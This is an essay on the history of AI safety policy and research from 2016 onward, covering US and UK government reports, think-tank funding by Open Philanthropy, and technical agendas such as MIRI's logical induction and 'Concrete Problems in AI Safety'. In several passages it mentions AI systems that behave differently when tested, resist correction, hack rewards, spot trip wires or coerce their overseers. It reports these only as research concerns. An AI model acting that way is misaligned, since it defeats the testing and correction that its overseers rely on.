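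Other problems hardly arise until a system is very capable. A cleaning robot can't stop anyone from unplugging it, so its manufacturer has little reason to study machines that resist correction. The manufacturer also doesn't need to know how to supervise a machine whose work is too difficult for people to judge, since anyone can see whether a floor is clean.

Testing works well now but might fail later. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the workshops that the best protection against unintended outcomes was to list everything bad that could happen and write tests for each. Such tests might have caught the error in a photo program that captioned some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". But they can't rule out a failure that nobody has listed, and they are unreliable if a machine can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

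The biggest gap was in economic policy. The council wanted a steady increase in basic AI research, and it quoted Jason Furman, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. If the fears were unfounded, faster progress would be good for growth, but if they were justified, it would leave less time to make advanced systems safe. The two cases might therefore call for different policies on the speed of research.

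In 2016, few of the people who were most worried asked the government to slow AI down. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* includes the institute's advice against "broad regulatory interventions", and MIRI called the council's recommendations on General AI reasonable. This is good evidence that the two sides wanted similar policies at the time, but not that they would still agree once powerful systems were close.

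### What people asked for in 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute sent the White House a list of four "shovel ready" research topics. The topics were supervising a system when human feedback is rare, making sure people can interrupt it, preventing it from taking its objective too literally, and letting it work out what people want without direct instruction. The Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for a longer list of topics. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers address the problem of human values before serious failures occurred.

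Opponents thought the subject rested on a misunderstanding. Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, gave the usual reply in his own submission, that the worry was about machines pursuing their programmed goals "all too well". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the better objection that without any quantifiable risk, officials should not talk as if the danger were known. But his point applies to alarming language more than to research, since one purpose of research is to find out how large a risk is.

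The AAAI, the scientific society behind the 2009 panel, said in its submission that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but that research on making AI safer was "urgently needed". It wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could still oversee them.

The council published a companion document on the same day, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). It has a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which begins with the possibility that AI systems may eventually improve themselves by rewriting their own software. This is the first step of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. To make such systems safe, the plan called for research on four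 things:

- designs that let a system check its own behaviour against its makers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for a system to infer its users' values
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

The last item is close to the mathematical work MIRI had been doing since 2013. Jason Matheny, who co-led the task force that wrote the plan, was director of the intelligence agencies' research arm and had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. His role may help explain the paragraph, although many officials contributed to the plan.

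The table compares some of the requests with the two documents.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on learning human values | FHI, Future of Life Institute, OpenAI | Included in the research plan, with no sum of money |
| Research on oversight and misleading rewards | FHI, Google's sister company X | Discussed in the report as problems for a cleaning robot |
| Research on systems that people can interrupt | FHI | Absent from the plan's paragraph on long-term safety |
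| A funded discipline of AI safety engineering | AAAI | Recommended to professional societies, not to funding agencies |
| Incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing | MIRI | No matching recommendation |
| No broad regulation of AI | MIRI | Adopted in effect |

Advocates had reason to be pleased that a federal research plan now described their subject as a proper field of study. But their requests that would have cost money or restrained developers were the least successful.

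### Watching for milestones

Because of the remaining uncertainty, the council recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials and maintain a list of milestones that might show General AI was approaching. It also recommended that the government monitor AI in other countries and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone soon.

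Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone. One was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as doing all ordinary housework as well as a person. Another was a single method for problems that had previously needed several. The third was progress on a specific obstacle, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. For example, a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might use that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry.

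These milestones were sensible choices. Within about seven years, large language models could translate between many languages and write poetry in them, all with one general method, though no robot could yet do the housework. Anyone tracking the three milestones would have been warned when two of them were met.

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. President Obama, in an interview that MIRI quoted, thought it prudent to look for benchmarks, and expected that later generations, over three to five decades, would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". The preparation argument implies that acting only then could be too late. The monitoring plan also relied on companies to share their progress voluntarily. The council recognised that competition might make laboratories more secretive, which would make monitoring harder just when it was most needed. The administration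 that was supposed to start the work had only three months left in office.

### Where the federal money went

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The research plan set priorities for such spending but did not allocate the money. It recommended prioritising "long-term" research, meaning basic research that companies would not fund because the benefits would take too long to arrive, rather than safety work specifically.

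The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran the programmes closest to the safety agenda. It invited proposals for the first, Explainable Artificial Intelligence, in August 2016, two months before the White House published its report. From 2017 to 2021, the programme funded work on machine-learning systems that could explain their output to users. DARPA had in mind an intelligence analyst deciding whether to trust a program's recommendation, or a soldier working with an autonomous vehicle. One award gave Oregon State University $6.5 million over four years.

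Assured Autonomy followed in 2017. Engineers can usually certify an aircraft's software before it flies, but a system that keeps learning may change after they approve it. The programme looked for ways to check such systems during design and in use. In 2019 DARPA announced a third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, to defend systems against deliberate attacks, such as stickers that make a car's vision software misread a road sign. The agency had already started a wider campaign, AI Next, with more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes over several years.

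The three DARPA programmes were meant to give soldiers and commanders equipment they could rely on. DARPA did not cite loss of control over superhuman AI as a reason for any of them. This partly supports the council's argument, because the government paid for work on explanation, assurance and security without settling whether the larger fears were justified. But it had no comparable programme for the four topics in the plan's paragraph on long-term safety. As with the 2003 nanotechnology law, officials had put superhuman AI on a list of approved subjects without giving it a budget.

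The National Science Foundation moved more slowly. In 2019 it and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the foundation opened a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It justified the programme by pointing to the growing abilities of AI systems and their use where failures have serious consequences. Open Philanthropy, a private donor, provided some of the money.

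The White House updated its research plan in 2019. The covering letter of the National Science and Technology Council's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) told agencies to prioritise AI research in their budgets and gave "maintaining American leadership" as a main reason. By then Congress had created a commission on AI and national security.

### The House of Commons asks for a commission

The British committee took up AI because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

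One of the witnesses to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had won a grant in the 2015 competition to study when safety work should happen. In May 2016 he told the committee to take AI experts' forecasts of human-level machines seriously, but he did not ask for a law. He thought it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively and advised members not to try. But he said that when they made rules for existing systems, they should ask whether the rules would still work if the systems became radically more powerful.

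The chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked whether research on verifying learning machines was scarce because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly the second. He conceded that for most technologies it would be too early, since research is easier once people have something to examine, and said that only the "potentially extreme transformational nature" of AI justified starting so soon. He was making a careful version of the arguments from neglect and stakes, acknowledging the main drawback of early research.

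People still joked about the subject. In the session before Cotton-Barratt's, members discussed *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics until Blackwood offered to draw them "back from the apocalyptic abyss".

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied organisations proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led in the 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. Warnock's inquiry was a good precedent for acting early, because it led to a law and a regulator while the technology was still young. But doctors were already using the procedure, so the inquiry's members knew what they had to regulate.

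The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) accepted much of this proposal. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field, but recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would examine "recent and potential developments" and advise on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. This remit could include superintelligence, and the committee quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". But the key issues on the committee's own list were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety.

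The government replied in January 2017 and did not create the commission. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles for AI, though that signal committed ministers to very little. The Royal Society was then running a project on data governance with the British Academy.

### The House of Lords finds the risks mundane

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed its own committee to consider the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. Researchers on existential risk again gave evidence. Beard and colleagues at Cambridge's two centres opened their *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) with the benefits of AI rather than extinction, and argued that how those benefits were distributed mattered as well as their size. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sent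 a separate submission.

*AI in the UK* (2018), from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was more dismissive of long-term risk than the Commons report. The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It did propose, as a general principle, that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people". Anyone worried about loss of control could support that principle, but it doesn't address machines that acquire such power without anyone intending it.

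The Lords' position was also riskier than the White House's. The American council had tried to find policies that would be right even if the fears were justified. The Lords relied on the fears being wrong, so they had no reason to recommend watching for signs that the fears were justified. *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a response from the London think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised the report the day after its publication for omitting superintelligence. But Rees (2018) called the report "timely and balanced" in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, although he had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

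Ministers broadly supported the Lords committee's recommendations. According to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), they pointed to a new Office for Artificial Intelligence, AI Council and Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, for which the government had set aside £9 million. Together these bodies did some of what the Commons had wanted a single commission to do. Their main tasks were to make Britain a leader in AI and to advise on the use of data. The Lords committee ceased to exist on the day it published its report, so it could not press ministers on anything they had left out.

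Both governments later took loss of control much more seriously, though the United States did so less consistently. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a new team that became the AI Safety Institute, more than ten times what it had promised the data ethics centre. In a Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). By late 2026 the British government wanted an international agreement on keeping AI under human control, but had not introduced a general AI law of its own. In the United States, President Biden issued an order in 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed several ways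 to regulate the most advanced systems, but Congress had passed none of them.

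## Think tanks and the argument from national competition, 2016–2020

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Competition with rivals gave American officials a familiar reason to study advanced AI, even if they had no interest in Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips. Policy institutes in Washington soon began hiring people who understood the subject.

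An official who accepts the argument from national competition only has to believe that AI will matter to armies and economies and that other states are working on it. The argument doesn't require a forecast of superintelligence or an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But people who fear falling behind want AI developers to hurry, which conflicts with the greater care that people who fear losing control of AI usually want.

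### Danzig's warning to the military

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, used the military's interest in new technology to draw attention to accidents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, published his report *Technology Roulette* in May 2018. In it, Danzig accepted that American forces had to seek technological superiority, but warned that "superiority is not synonymous with security".

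Superior weapons deter attacks because an enemy who expects to lose has reason not to start a war, but they don't prevent accidents. New technologies also spread quickly, often to countries that spend less on safety, and an escaped pathogen or faulty AI system abroad could harm Americans too. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and thought the American national security establishment would lose control of its own creations "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways".

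The usual answer was that a human would always make the final decision to use force. Danzig thought this offered little protection, because commanders get most of their information from computers and so can't check it independently. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) gave the example of a Patriot missile battery that mistook a British jet for an enemy in 2003. The operator did not override the system in time, and both airmen died.

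Danzig used "loss of control" differently from Bostrom, to mean accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system rather than any single part. His example was the outbreak of the First World War, when railways, telegraphs and rigid mobilisation plans together pushed leaders towards striking first. None of these dangers requires a machine with its own goals. His remedies, such as designing systems to fail safely and agreeing on shared controls with opponents, would help against ordinary errors and might help with more capable machines, but they do not address how to control a machine that resists correction.

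Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $260,000 in 2017 so that Danzig could finish the manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy agreed with many of his concerns and considered him "a particularly good person to spread this type of message" because of his experience. In September 2018 it added $400,352, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*, and Danzig used this money to present his ideas to more officials in the United States and abroad.

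### Fifty-five million dollars for Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was more than eighty times what the foundation had spent on Danzig's work and nearly twice its grant to OpenAI. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had drawn up a checklist for new programmes when he was head of the intelligence agencies' research arm. One question on the checklist was whether the United States would regret developing a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

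Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in a document titled *Georgetown University*. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept improving quickly. The effects of such action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so the foundation made the preparation argument that officials should have good advisers in place beforehand. It also agreed with Danzig that national security officials were often too focused on superiority, and warned that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous.

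CSET's main funder wanted to put cautious, well-informed people where officials who thought America had to win a race would listen to them, though it did not argue this itself. Matheny was unusually suitable because he had government experience, was respected in intelligence circles and took the risks of new technology seriously.

Part of the published case was less independent than it looked. The foundation cited *Technology Roulette* in support of its view of officials and disclosed in a footnote that it had funded "outreach about the report", but its money had also helped Danzig revise and publish the report. Danzig had drafted the manuscript before he received the grant, so the foundation did not buy his opinion, but it had chosen to support the report because it already agreed with it.

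The foundation admitted that the grant might be premature, since the risks were speculative and poorly understood, and that CSET might attract harmful early regulation by drawing attention to AI. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, and that August the foundation recommended another $38.92 million, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The new grant suggests that the centre had become less dependent on him than the foundation had feared.

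### What CSET studied

CSET described its purpose without mentioning catastrophe. In its mission statement, which appears in *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), it promised to study the effects of new technologies on security, give policymakers nonpartisan analysis and prepare a generation of them for the "challenges and opportunities" ahead. Matheny justified starting with AI by saying that demand for policy analysis had grown much faster than supply, a version of the neglect argument that any official could accept.

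In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he divided the first research agenda into three streams:

- scientific and industrial competitiveness, including how countries compared in investment, data and hardware
- the movement of talent and knowledge, including trade rules, immigration and the theft of information
- the interaction of AI with other strategic technologies, including how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation

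Accidents were the last item in the third stream. Matheny said people should worry less about how powerful AI systems were than about how "brittle and fragile" they were. He thought they were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber", after the uncontrollably bouncy rubber in a Disney film, than to Skynet, the hostile military computer in the *Terminator* films. This was an accurate description of AI in 2019, but Open Philanthropy had made the grant under its programme on *advanced* AI, and the brittleness of current systems was only part of its concern.

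CSET's review of its first three years, in which it published 165 reports, gives a good idea of its priorities. The review has special features on foreign talent, the American workforce, computer chips, cybersecurity, China and a map of scientific research, but none on safety. It mentions a brief on AI accidents and plans for more work on testing, but does not discuss superintelligence or machines that escape human control. The Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in 2019 for its cybersecurity programme, and accident risk was the last of that programme's four opening topics (Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*).

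CSET's supporters could reasonably defend this emphasis. Officials would probably have ignored a new institute that began by warning about human extinction, and practical knowledge of chips or immigration could be useful later for other purposes. CSET found, for example, that China depended on the United States and its allies for key chipmaking equipment, and that export controls would work only if those countries acted together. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSET's research on the supply chain could help a government stay ahead of a rival, or perhaps one day enforce an agreement that limits dangerous AI.

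### RAND sets superintelligence aside

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, which has advised the American military since the 1940s, held three workshops on whether AI might make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040. About fifteen to twenty people attended each, including AI researchers, nuclear specialists and government officials. RAND considered superintelligence but decided that it had little bearing on the question of nuclear war.

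In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) described four possible futures, in which AI progress might stall, continue steadily, jump ahead while leaving machines fallible, or produce a superintelligence. They concentrated on the middle two. A superintelligence would either save humanity from nuclear war or have many other ways to destroy it, so nuclear strategy would hardly matter.

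Geist and Lohn gave more attention to missiles that move around on trucks or trains. A country can deter attack if enough of its missiles would survive a first strike, and moving them makes them hard to find. A launcher can also move while the attacking warhead is in flight, so an attacker who finds it may still miss. Geist and Lohn reported that even with a flight time of only ten minutes, an attacker would need three large W88 warheads to cover the area a single launcher could reach. But AI could contribute to a catastrophe without working very well or disobeying anyone, because a government that merely *believes* its enemy's AI can track its launchers may build more weapons or strike before it loses the launchers.

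This is a convincing argument for studying fallible AI. Their reason for setting superintelligence aside was weaker, because they considered only the world after such a machine exists. A government that expects its rival to have a superintelligence next year has a reason to attack now. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) later built a strategy around this possibility. They argued that states would sabotage any rival that aggressively sought dominance through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

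The workshops also considered how governments might control AI. Several AI researchers suggested that some form of control might be possible because few factories made specialised chips. Many other participants were sceptical, and some said that controlling AI itself might require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers. The suggestion about chips looks more far-sighted now than it must have seemed in 2017.

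RAND paid for this work with gifts from its supporters and its own operating income. It thanked participants only as a group, so outsiders can't tell which specialists held which views. By 2025 RAND had a project on the geopolitics of general AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, treated a race to build such systems as a possible source of instability.

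### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress adopted the competition argument in August 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's mandate included America's competitiveness, other countries' progress and the risks of military AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later wrote about superintelligence with Hendrycks and Wang, chaired the fifteen-member commission. The other members included Matheny; Eric Horvitz, who had organised the 2009 panel of AI scientists; and Andrew Moore, who had advised the White House to list possible failures and test for them.

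The commission's final report, in March 2021, opened with the warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

To make military systems safer, they recommended more research on testing and reliability, and talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect a crisis. They also wanted the United States to reaffirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from both rivals. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that other countries would obey it.

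The report ran to more than 700 pages and discussed general AI only in a short passage. The commissioners wrote that more general abilities could lead to sudden leaps and new risks, and that technical advances might be necessary to keep systems aligned with people's goals and values. They advised the government to monitor progress and invest accordingly. The passage went a little further than the 2016 White House report because it came from a national security body and used the language of alignment. However, the commissioners gave a figure only for the research they wanted for competition, not for alignment research.

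### The case against alarm

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, thought that talk of AI catastrophe was dangerous. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize named after English workers who smashed textile machines, to the "alarmists" who had warned about AI the year before, singling out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

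Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, objected to the two men's language, such as Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". He did not think either man opposed technology, and he acknowledged that Musk was paying for safety research. But he argued that AI could raise productivity and wages, and that frightening predictions would make politicians and the public less willing to support it. He expected this to reduce research and slow adoption, so that people would lose real benefits because of a danger that might never arise. ITIF had invited Stuart Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares to present the other side at a public debate in June 2015.

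Atkinson was right that delay does harm, since a medical tool that arrives five years late cannot help the patients who needed it in the meantime. Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, also worried about premature regulation, both in 2016 and when it funded CSET, so it agreed with Atkinson more than the mocking award suggests.

His prediction about the effect of alarm was less accurate. Investment in AI grew rapidly after 2015, and governments competed to attract it. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 partly because he was worried about who would control the technology, and critics of that decision could fairly complain that alarm had sped up AI development.

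ITIF also cited national competition to argue against caution. In 2019 its Center for Data Innovation ranked the United States ahead of China and the European Union in AI, and warned that China was catching up. Officials who accepted the competition argument could therefore use it to justify CSET's research on risks or ITIF's opposition to restrictions.

### Whether competition makes AI more dangerous

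Paul Scharre, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, warned against treating AI development as a race. In an article that CNAS (2019) excerpted, he argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from believing they were in a race, because that belief would lead all of them to field AI before it was safe. He repeated the warning in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and also argued there that military competition in AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race. His case against racing did not depend on the fear of a robot uprising, which he did not share.

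Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution described competition over AI as what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One state develops AI to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both may end up less secure even though neither wanted a conflict.

Supporters of competition can reply that a careful country should hurry if a careless one would otherwise get there first. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is *a* if the careful country wins and *b*, a larger number, if its rival does. Hurrying improves the careful country's chance of winning by *d*. But its rival hurries too, and haste adds *h* to the chance of an accident whoever wins. The overall chance of an accident then changes by

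h − d × (b − a).

If *a* is 5%, *b* is 10% and *d* is 20 percentage points, for example, hurrying lowers the overall chance of an accident only if haste itself adds less than one percentage point to the risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the debate had good estimates. The example also omits other reasons governments want to win, such as wealth and military power, which may tempt them to hurry even when they know it makes accidents more likely.

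CSET sometimes made the race look less urgent. In 2019 its researchers found that a widely repeated $70 billion estimate of China's annual spending on AI research was probably about ten times too high. Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon research director, recalled colleagues citing CSET to make the point that China was "not 10 feet tall". But CSET also helped two members of Congress propose guidelines for the "large-scale development and deployment" of AI for national security.

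In a CSET brief on AI safety among the great powers, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania warned that talk of an arms race could make matters worse, and recommended discussions with China and Russia to prevent misunderstandings. They admitted that working together on safety might also help rivals deploy more reliable weapons sooner. This is a drawback, but governments accept other safety measures that also help rivals. Danzig, for example, wanted the United States to help its opponents control their technologies because their accidents could harm Americans.

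Open Philanthropy also funded some international cooperation, giving CNAS $101,187 for experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to discuss ways to reduce the risks of military AI. This grant was less than 0.2% of the size of CSET's founding grant.

### Donors and influence in Washington

By early 2022 CSET's experts had testified to Congress a dozen times and advised on several laws, and 19 former staff and students had moved into public service. Its research on chips contributed to the commission's final report, although Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET. Helen Toner had handled Open Philanthropy's first grant for Danzig's work before she became CSET's director of strategy.

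Most of CSET's early money came from one donor, as the following table shows.

| Institute | Work | Disclosed funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Founding grant, 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million |
| CSET | AI and cybersecurity, 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million |
| CSET | General support, 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $46.9 million |
| CNAS | Danzig's report and outreach, 2017–2018 | Open Philanthropy | $660,352 |
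| CNAS | International group on military AI | Open Philanthropy | $101,187 |
| RAND | Workshops on AI and nuclear war, 2017 | Gifts and operating income | Not given |

The criticism grew in 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022, had received more than $15 million from the foundation in 2023 and had helped draft parts of President Biden's order on AI. Critics argued that one donor was drawing officials' attention away from bias and lost jobs towards distant catastrophes, and perhaps towards rules that would favour the largest AI companies. The organisations denied that donors controlled their work. RAND's standard statement is that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

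Even if that statement is true, the critics may have a point, because a donor can influence a debate by choosing which subjects and people to support. Open Philanthropy could affect what Washington discussed without altering any CSET report, since CSET might not have existed without its grant. CSET said that long-term funding freed its researchers from short contracts and let them study chips before most officials saw their importance.

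Open Philanthropy had worried most about accidents, emergent effects and an excessive focus on superiority, but CSET's early research was mainly about talent, chips and China. This does not suggest that the donor dictated CSET's agenda. Officials' questions seem to have influenced the research more than the donor's fears did. Readers could compare the donor's concerns with the research because Open Philanthropy had published its reasons and doubts along with the size of the grant.

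## How the justifications shaped which safety research was done

CSET's researchers mostly studied what officials wanted to know. Technical safety researchers answered to donors and other scientists, and by 2016 they were following two quite different programmes. One was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, most of which was done by MIRI. The other was machine-learning safety, which aims to make systems that learn from data work reliably and pursue their intended goals. Researchers can test this work on existing programs.

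Supporters of agent foundations relied on the arguments about stakes and preparation. Supporters of machine-learning safety could use those arguments too, but they could also argue that their research was already useful, which helped them justify it to colleagues who never expected superintelligence.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in 2014, argued that "foundational research" could begin at once and would make aligned systems easier to develop later. They wanted to know how to design an agent that would behave as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined. Soares feared that AI developers who did not understand reasoning well enough would make early mistakes they could not correct. He later compared such mistakes to a decision from the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece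 of text with a special character instead of recording its length. The choice seemed minor, but it was still causing security flaws decades later. However, programmers discovered the problem with C by using it, and supporters of machine-learning safety hoped to discover mistakes in AI the same way.

### Putting a price on the digits of pi

Logical uncertainty was one of MIRI's main research problems. Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as tomorrow's weather, but not ignorance about mathematics, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore know every digit of pi. A real machine has limited time, and until it has calculated a distant digit, it should presumably give each possible value a probability of 10%.

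In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI made this idea precise with logical induction, which works like a market. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and the price of a share serves as the statement's probability. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can turn a limited stake into unlimited profit.

Suppose the market charges 20 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7" whenever the digit is too distant to calculate yet. A trader who sells all these shares collects 20 cents each time and has to pay out $1 about one time in ten. The average profit per share is

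$0.20 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.10.

The trader can repeat this forever, so the prices fail the test, and a market that passes it must settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a program can set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, though the program is far too slow for practical use. Any mathematician can check the proof, but it doesn't show that a future AI system would reason anything like this.

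### Penalising a broken vase

In a typical machine-learning safety problem, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Because the reward depends only on the box, the robot will knock over the vase if that saves even a little time. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could never list everything else in the room that the robot should leave alone.

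Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered penalising change itself. In the simplest version, the robot maximises

task reward − λ × d(s, s₀),

where d is the distance between the room's present state, s, and its original state, s₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This fails because the robot now has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is a poor standard for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The answer also depends on how the program represents the room, since a spinning fan may count as something constant or as something that never stops changing.

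Another approach is to limit the robot's influence. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings, but Amodei and his colleagues noticed that it gave odd results. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot has only two choices, to press it or not.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested testing penalties for side effects in a simulated room full of vases, with a new layout each time, to see whether a robot could learn to avoid obstacles that nobody had told it about. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds later included a similar test, described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), in which an agent has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings irreversibly. Unlike work on logical induction, this research offered experiments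 that a student could run on an ordinary computer and that quickly showed when an idea did not work.

### The robot that cleans an office

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was the most influential statement of the machine-learning programme. It set out five problems and illustrated them all with a cleaning robot, which later appeared in the White House's 2016 report.

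| Problem | What causes it | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things that matter | It knocks over a vase to finish sooner |
| Reward hacking | The goal has a loophole | It covers a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check the work often enough | It throws away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
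| Safe exploration | The system learns by trial and error | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses its office methods on a factory floor |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) presented its five research problems as causes of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected the problems to grow as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex environments. They also argued that even small accidents might cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems, a reason any company could accept. Olah (2016), announcing the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision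 to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research.

Older fears about superintelligence still appear in the paper's details. The paper warns that if a person supplies a robot's reward, the robot may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It also suggests "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose a cheating system, but adds that a sufficiently capable system might recognise them as traps. Readers who already held the older fears would recognise both points, while others could treat them as ordinary engineering.

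*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written by researchers with close ties to the field's donors. Four of them (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano) were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition supported Christiano, and Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications to that competition. The authors thanked Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey for helpful discussions. Within days of the paper's release, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it in a post of the same title as a guide to the research his foundation would be most excited to fund.

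Some of the people who had advised Open Philanthropy on when powerful AI might arrive also helped define what counted as useful work on its risks. The problems followed naturally from the authors' technical work, and researchers had already studied some of them, such as safe exploration, for years, so this overlap does not show that the foundation dictated the agenda. But researchers seeking grants now had a list of topics that the largest donor had publicly endorsed.

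Even MIRI, which had a rival research programme, called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* later called it a landmark. Eight years after the paper appeared, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot and much the same list of problems to explain AI safety. The paper would probably have been less widely used if its argument had required belief in an intelligence explosion.

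### The experts' verdict on MIRI

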